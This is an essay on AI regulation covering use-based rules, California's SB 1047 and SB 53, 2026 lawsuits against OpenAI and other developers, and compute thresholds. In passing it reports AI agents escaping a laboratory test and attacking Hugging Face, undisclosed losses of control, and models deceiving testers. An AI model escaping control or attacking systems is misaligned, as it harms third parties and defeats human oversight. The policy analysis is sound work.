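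Use-based rules can also deal with new dangers as they appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. These apply whether the trader is a person, a simple program or a frontier model. Someone can believe that AI is a normal technology and still support many new laws about it. In a review in Jotwell, an online journal, a legal scholar points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

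Some dangers, though, such as the theft of an unreleased model, do not arise from any particular use that the law could regulate. A tendency to deceive testers would be present in every product built on the model. If the law covered only uses, thousands of businesses would each have to look for it without access to the training process, while the developer could look once with better tools. Laws about uses also do little to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law against hacking. These are reasons to add duties for developers, but they do not weaken the case for regulating hospitals and employers, and the European Union's AI Act regulates all three.

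### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that slow adoption offers little protection from criminals. Someone can use AI to attack a hospital that has not adopted it. To deal with misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Power companies can hire people to attack their systems and find the weak points, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Such defences help whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old one or no AI at all.

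The critics' main precedent is computer security. Worms that spread through the early internet caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites and search engines. The response was better browsers, faster patches and "bug bounties" (payments to people who report flaws), rather than restrictions on who could own a computer. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders a lot because defenders had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing.

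Restricting access to models looks fragile by comparison. The nuclear powers could limit the spread of weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI, because the methods are well known and rivals catch up within months. Belfield counts only a few companies in the chip supply chain, which suggests that AI does have a bottleneck, at least for now. But that bottleneck would not help against a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are already public. A country that relied on restriction alone could also be left with no defence if a single discovery made training cheap.

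That is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against delay. Suppose a new model can break into 5,000 hospital systems, and hospitals can fix 1,000 a month. If the developer gives defenders access four months before everyone else, 1,000 systems remain exposed on release day instead of 5,000. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluation before release could give defenders time in this way. A delay helps only if hospitals use it to fix their systems, so the two policies depend on each other more than the debate suggests.

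Resilience also depends on governments doing many ordinary things well, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government has a poor record of this. Legislatures would have to fund the work, agencies would have to cooperate, and schools and small towns would have to act on warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve that record than resort to emergency powers, which is reasonable as a long-term aim. But a fair comparison of resilience and restriction has to assume an equally competent government for both.

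These critics see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But schools and hospitals then have to pay for it. California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Resilience is also little help against an AI takeover or human extinction.

### Is a separate tier heavy-handed?

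Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, puts the burden on someone other than the culprit, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. By that measure, an emergency order forbidding a company to release a model is about as extraordinary as a policy can be. A statute that makes frontier developers test their models and report accidents is much less so. It is precautionary, but a legislature has to pass it, and it puts the burden on developers, who bear some responsibility if their own agents escape. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency and auditing requirements among the policies that both camps can support.

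#### Compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates concern the European Union's rules for high-risk uses. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that for an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, gave much higher estimates in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He expected the Act to cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small business with a high-risk system up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that such numbers come from treating a company with no quality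 controls as typical.

Whoever is right, these are costs of use-based regulation, which critics of a separate tier usually prefer. A start-up that sells a hiring tool would have to pay them. Duties on frontier developers are probably more expensive for each company, but those companies are much bigger. A $5 million safety programme would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run, though delay would probably cost the developer more than the programme.

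#### Protection of incumbents

The fixed costs of complying with regulation hurt a small company more than a large one, so regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. The usual remedy is a threshold high enough to exempt small firms, so that the separate tier burdens only the incumbents. This works well for most start-ups but badly for the few trying to catch up with the leaders, because they must cross the threshold to compete. A compliance cost of $5 million would be a large expense for a laboratory that has raised $200 million in total, but Google would barely notice it.

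Licences would favour established companies more than reporting duties would. An established company has lawyers who know the officials, while a newcomer may run out of money waiting for approval.

#### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor what people do with the model, fix a flaw in every copy or take it back. A law that required the developer to prevent all misuse would make publishing too risky, and so would in effect ban open weights. Researchers, small companies and people who defend computer systems would be worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that serious attempts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would also lead governments to ban open weights, since restricting closed models achieves little while open ones are a few months behind.

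The same facts support testing an open model before its release, because the developer cannot recall it afterward. An open-weight developer can meet a duty to test and to take reasonable care, but it cannot bear liability for anything a stranger later does with the weights. Much of the dispute is about which of these a law would impose.

#### Licensing on speculation

The most convincing charge is that an official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or favour a friend's company. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying sign of how officials might use such control. They also recall that the government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations relaxed the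 restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Critics want supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop: for example, whether they would ban open weights, approve each new model, or restrict where researchers can travel. These are fair questions, and anyone who wants a licensing agency ought to answer them. They matter much less for a law that gives officials information but no veto. The critics' claim that the dangers are speculative has also weakened since July 2026. Extinction is still a prediction, but AI agents have now broken out of a laboratory's test and attacked another company.

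### SB 1047

Californians argued over most of this in 2024 when they debated SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that February. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

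Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to guard it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

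OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would harm open-source developers and academic research. Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made some of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

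Several criticisms of the bill as heavy-handed fit its final version poorly. It did not require a licence, and Wiener had dropped a proposed new agency. The requirement to be able to shut down a model covered only copies the developer controlled, so developers could still publish weights. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which is some evidence that it would not have protected incumbents, though a large company may also oppose a state law because it hopes for a federal one it can influence.

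California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

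In Newsom's view, then, the bill covered both too little and too much. Both complaints rest on the idea that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, which is also central to use-based regulation. The first complaint is a weak reason for a veto, because Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for another one on smaller models. A false sense of security would be a real harm, but he offered no evidence that the bill would have given the public one. The second complaint is stronger, though many of the bill's duties concerned theft and catastrophic abilities, which don't depend on how customers use the model.

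Newsom gave OpenAI the veto it wanted, but his objection that the bill neglected weaker AI is in tension with the company's 2023 position. He still saw a need for precaution, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that also singles out frontier developers.

### Can ordinary law reach frontier developers?

A separate tier of rules is less necessary if existing law already deals with reckless AI companies. Two cases filed in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 will help show whether it does. Both use California's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates frontier models and forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

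#### California against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also says the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. The company told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

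The state wants court orders to end these practices and the public nuisance (an interference with rights the whole community shares) that it says they create. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations and return money it obtained improperly, and it seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and its foundation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court counted every customer the company misled, the total could run into billions. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on how a court counts violations, which no developer can predict.

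"Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", Bonta said in a statement quoted by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*. He said the law forbids building or testing things that can hurt people without proper safeguards. This view treats AI as a normal technology. In the United States, carmakers must also meet federal safety standards before they sell a car, and toymakers need outside tests of toys for young children. Treating AI like these products would mean both lawsuits and rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

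OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This objection has some merit as a point about the limits of lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. The state has also struggled to get information. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and accuses OpenAI of answering with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A standing duty to report incidents would not depend on an investigation that starts after the damage is done. The case is at an early stage and the allegations are unproven.

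#### The nonprofits against five developers

The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division four days before Bonta sued. They ask for far more than Bonta does. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

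Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies they are suing. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose first plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a roughly 25% chance the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits use these warnings and past incidents to argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

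The nonprofits may first have to establish that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike an attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, but to win, the nonprofits would still have to convince the judge that developing a general-purpose technology is an unlawful or unfair business practice. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

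If they won, ordinary law would have produced something much harsher than SB 1047. A judge with no technical staff and no duty to consult anyone else would issue the order, which would apply only to five leading developers and so in effect create a separate tier. Other plaintiffs want courts to act as licensing agencies. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want the company to show that any self-improving AI is aligned with human values before building it, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). People who oppose licensing because it gives officials too much discretion have even more reason to oppose these requests.

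Existing law can also work against caution. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A developer could therefore be sued both for moving too fast and for agreeing with its rivals to slow down. Congress could reduce this conflict by specifying which safety agreements antitrust law allows.

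## How laws decide which models count as powerful

Newsom objected that SB 1047 used size to decide which models it covered, but SB 53 does so too. Legislators worry about what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody can determine that by inspecting the model. If a statute simply covered "dangerous models", companies would not know whether they had broken it until a judge ruled. So legislators keep setting thresholds on size, which companies can measure and which tends to rise with danger.

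### Counting operations

Laws usually use training compute to decide which models count as powerful. The usual estimate is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. To predict the next token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

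C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly five times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little under half of California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold, the developer would have to train a model of this size on about 83 trillion tokens. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and N includes only the parameters in that part. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion at a time therefore has the same training compute as this one.

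An inspector could check the reported compute against the hardware. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed on average. Together they performed 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the training took 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. If the developer reported only a tenth of the true compute, that would account for about 7 days, and it would have to explain how the chips were used for the other 62.

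*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that there is no standard definition of which computing to count toward a model's total. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The EU counts all the computing used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating synthetic training data. California's total also includes fine-tuning and later modifications, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

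These additions vary widely in size. Fine-tuning the example model on another 100 billion tokens adds 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which increases the total by 0.25%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can add far more because the model must generate many long attempts.

### Cost, revenue and tests

Legislators have also used or considered other measures, and each fails in its own way.

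| Measure | Catches | Misses | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models from very large training runs, even before release | Small or efficient models with dangerous abilities | Easy with the developer's records, hard from outside |
| Training cost | Expensive training runs | Powerful models that were cheap to train | Needs accounts, and a price for chips the developer owns |
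| Developer revenue | Companies that can afford the duties | Well-funded developers with few sales | Easy, from ordinary accounts |
| Tested capability | Dangerous abilities in a model of any size | Abilities that testers overlook or the model hides | Needs specialists and access to a finished model |

SB 1047 had a cost threshold of $100 million alongside its compute threshold. A cost threshold is easy for legislators to explain, but a change in chip rental prices could move the same model across it. The example model took about 33 million chip-hours to train, which comes to $67 million at $2 an hour and $100 million at $3. Chips also give more operations per dollar each year, so a fixed cost threshold gradually exempts larger training runs.

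Revenue measures the company rather than the model, but a revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms from paperwork, and SB 53 uses one for that purpose. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. However, a revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a very large model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI, raised billions while it had no product. Such a firm may also be less able than Google to pay for a disaster, which would strengthen the liability argument for regulating it.

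A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several measures of a developer's size, including revenue, compute, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees in AI work. It also has a requirement about what the developer's systems can do. This approach would cover a rich start-up with no sales, but a company would have to do much more work to find out whether the law applied to it.

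Testing for dangerous abilities is the most direct approach, but the tests are expensive and unreliable. Otherwise there would be little reason to use anything else. Developers can also run them only on a model that already exists, so the results come too late to trigger a duty to protect the model from theft during training. The approach is also circular, because officials would have to test every model to find out which ones the law required someone to test.

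General performance rises more smoothly with compute than any particular ability does. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That may be so, but a hacking program does harm only if it works. A compute threshold is therefore a fairly good guide to how capable a model is overall, but a poor guide to when it will acquire a specific dangerous skill.

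OpenAI recently suggested using perplexity, or the loss from which it is calculated, to decide which models count as powerful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning. A threshold on total compute would include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

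### The thresholds in force and proposed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the lower threshold is still a useful precedent because it partly addresses Newsom's complaint that small, specialised models can also be dangerous.

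The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold now in force. Its test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute.

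SB 53 is simpler. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

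New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that sells its models across the country therefore faces similar rules in all three states.

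US Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November 2026. It would set minimum federal rules that states could exceed, and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That risk depends heavily on how a developer uses a model in its own research, so training compute is a particularly indirect measure of it.

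The sharpest dispute over a compute threshold is about another text, a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic wrote, which sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, and that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge over small developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

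Sacks is right that a threshold far below the frontier will eventually cover companies nobody meant it to cover, but his factor of 100 looked much more doubtful four days later.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Another Anthropic employee, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

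Some of the most capable models in the world exceeded the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill by less than a factor of ten, and California's law did not count them as frontier models. This makes the draft look less self-serving than Sacks suggested, because a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted most of Anthropic's own releases.

SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic itself. Kaplan's statement does not rule out larger models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guessed that the company's top models, Fable and Mythos, took more than 10^26 operations to train. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, even if they later train only smaller ones.

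But a covered developer can still have models that the law doesn't cover. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, so a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations would not need one. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the statute also defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's work with a frontier model. Legislators excluded models below the compute threshold deliberately, and the analysis for the California Assembly lists the exclusion among the changes they made to answer the bill's opponents. The same gap exists in any state whose law applies its duties only to frontier models.

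The gap matters more for a newcomer than for Anthropic, which has to maintain a safety framework for its largest models and may well apply it to the others. A company that matched one of those frontier-advancing Claude models using 8 × 10^25 operations, and had never trained anything larger, would not be a frontier developer in California. That would be true even if it had $10 billion in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

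Officials may not hear about everything that goes wrong, even with models that cross the threshold. California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's separate threshold for reporting incidents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens one of the main arguments for using compute, that others can verify it. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks that several of them were below 10^26. If a careful outsider can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, a regulator needs the developer's records. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria for reviewing the state's definitions, including whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Compute meets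 that criterion only if one of those parties has a right to inspect the developer's records.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability costs C₀ today, its cost after *t* years is then

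C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, it falls tenfold when 6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^25 in about 15 months. A law that covered this capability at first would soon stop covering it, although the capability would be just as dangerous and many more companies could afford it.

The rate is uncertain. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which means the tenfold drop in required compute takes about 30 months. Small developers may not get the full benefit, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his made-up example, one technique improves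 efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Improvements measured at the frontier may therefore overstate how much compute smaller training runs save. Even the slower rate would make a threshold badly out of date within a few years.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. As a result, more and more models cross a fixed threshold, including ones that are no longer near the frontier, which also makes the threshold outdated.

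Given these two trends, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall sixfold in a year, to about 1.7 × 10^25, to keep covering the same capability, but rise about 4.5-fold, to 4.5 × 10^26, to keep covering only the frontier. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 27.

Whether legislators should lower or raise the threshold over time depends on why the law exists. If they fear a known ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, they should lower it, and will eventually regulate hundreds of developers. If they fear abilities that nobody has seen yet, they should raise it and concentrate on the newest models. Raising it makes more sense if defences improve in the meantime, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, because an ability that was dangerous last year may then do less harm. Much of the disagreement about 10^25 and 10^26 seems to me to be about the law's purpose, with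 Sacks assuming that it is to guard against abilities not yet seen.

California can make either correction only slowly. The Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. If a recommendation in January 2027 led to a law that took effect a year later, efficiency could improve sixfold in between. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation approves of SB 53's limited scope but thinks the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating what counts as "frontier".

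### How many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will be above each threshold by the end of 2028. Its ranges have a 90% chance of containing the true number, if the assumptions hold.

| Threshold | April 2025 (estimate) | End of 2028 (median) | End of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
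| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They started from the total compute the world will use for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record of training suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

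The forecast could be too high or too low for a given law. The EU will not regulate a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and its rules may not cover some image and video generators. If public estimates of compute have been too high for Claude, they may also be too high for other companies' models, in which case fewer models have crossed the thresholds than the databases show. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may acquire duties by doing so, and the data cover only "notable" models, which excludes many smaller ones.

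Even the low end of the range would be a problem for a regulator that plans to examine each model closely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its projections that regulators using a compute threshold will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. There will be far fewer developers than models, though, because a leading company may release several models a year. That is an argument for applying routine duties to the company and saving detailed examinations for new models.

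A threshold could instead move automatically with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would be within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which an agency could plan for.

Under such a relative threshold, a model can lose its coverage because a competitor trains a larger one. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is covered. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the first model is no longer covered, though it is just as dangerous as before. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' secret training runs to work out their own duties. California's reviewers have to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and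 a relative threshold does badly on that criterion unless the state publishes a fixed number for each year.

### Ways to stay below the threshold

A developer can also get a powerful model without a training run that looks large enough to produce one. Some developers may do this to avoid the law, but most of the methods are popular simply because they save money.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Say a teacher that uses 2 trillion parameters per token writes 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion parameters trains on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so:

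- The student's own training takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The teacher's writing takes 2 × (2 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a law counted only the student's training, this model would fall far below every general threshold now in force. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which brings the total to 2.15 × 10^25, above its threshold. So the counting method can matter as much as the threshold itself. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

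#### Model expansion and reuse

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that other researchers had identified for getting frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs.

Expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, which saves the developer from repeating the early training. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model doubles its size and trains it on another 25 trillion tokens. The second run takes 6 × 10^25 operations. Neither run reaches 10^26 alone, but together they total 1.08 × 10^26.

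California counts compute cumulatively, so both training runs should count when one developer does them. The result is less clear when a second company expands an open-weight model, because it may not know how much compute the first company used.

#### Compute spent when the model runs

Inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it, will probably be the most important gap. A model can think for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a working attack on a computer system, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^100). For the 200-billion-parameter model, 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 4 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. Making many attempts works best when the user can easily tell which one succeeded, as is usually the case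 with hacking.

In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's order accounted for this. Software that connects models to tools, or to one another, similarly lets them do more without additional training. Counting the training operations used for the Hugging Face agents would not have shown what they could do together.

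A law could also try to regulate inference, for example by having the cloud companies that rent out chips check who their largest customers are and keep records of heavy use. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how people run models, and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a determined government, and many become much less effective once people run open-weight models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run does. I expect legislators to accept checks on very large customers long before general monitoring.

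### Compute as a first filter

Compute can still serve as an initial filter, which is mostly how its defenders propose to use it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to detect models that may be risky. Developers would have to notify the government of these models, and evaluations would help determine which precautions the developers must take. *The role of compute thresholds* likewise describes a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Used this way, the threshold spares almost every university and small company from having to find out whether its model is dangerous.

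To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose developers release 300 significant models a year, 12 of them have a dangerous ability, and a proper evaluation costs $1 million.

| Who gets evaluated | Models | Cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | $300 million | 0 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 60 | $60 million | 1 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 15 | $15 million | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 costs $45 million and identifies four additional dangerous models, which seems worthwhile if any of them could cause a disaster. The 49 harmless models above 10^25 each undergo one unnecessary evaluation and then face no further requirements. If crossing the threshold instead brought permanent audits at $20 million a year per model, auditing those 49 would cost nearly $1 billion annually, and Sacks's complaint would be strong. So a threshold that only triggers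 a closer look should be lower than one that triggers the full set of duties, and a legislature can set both.

The EU comes closer to this design than California does. Its presumption is rebuttable, and officials can also cover models below the threshold when they have other reasons for concern. California relies on the threshold alone, so its law doesn't cover an efficient model below 10^26, however capable it is. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a bigger problem for SB 53 than for the AI Act. The AI Act probably still covers many of the same models, but this is uncertain because backslashN quotes the disclosure as saying that many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26.

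A compute threshold still needs a backup for the models that fall below it. That could be a much lower threshold for biological models, as in Biden's order, or a power to review any model that does well on an inexpensive test or is involved in a serious incident. California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies, set by the state rather than by the companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts them, a developer just below the 10^26 threshold will have some duties instead of none, so the exact threshold will matter less.

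## What the stricter rules require and which harms they miss

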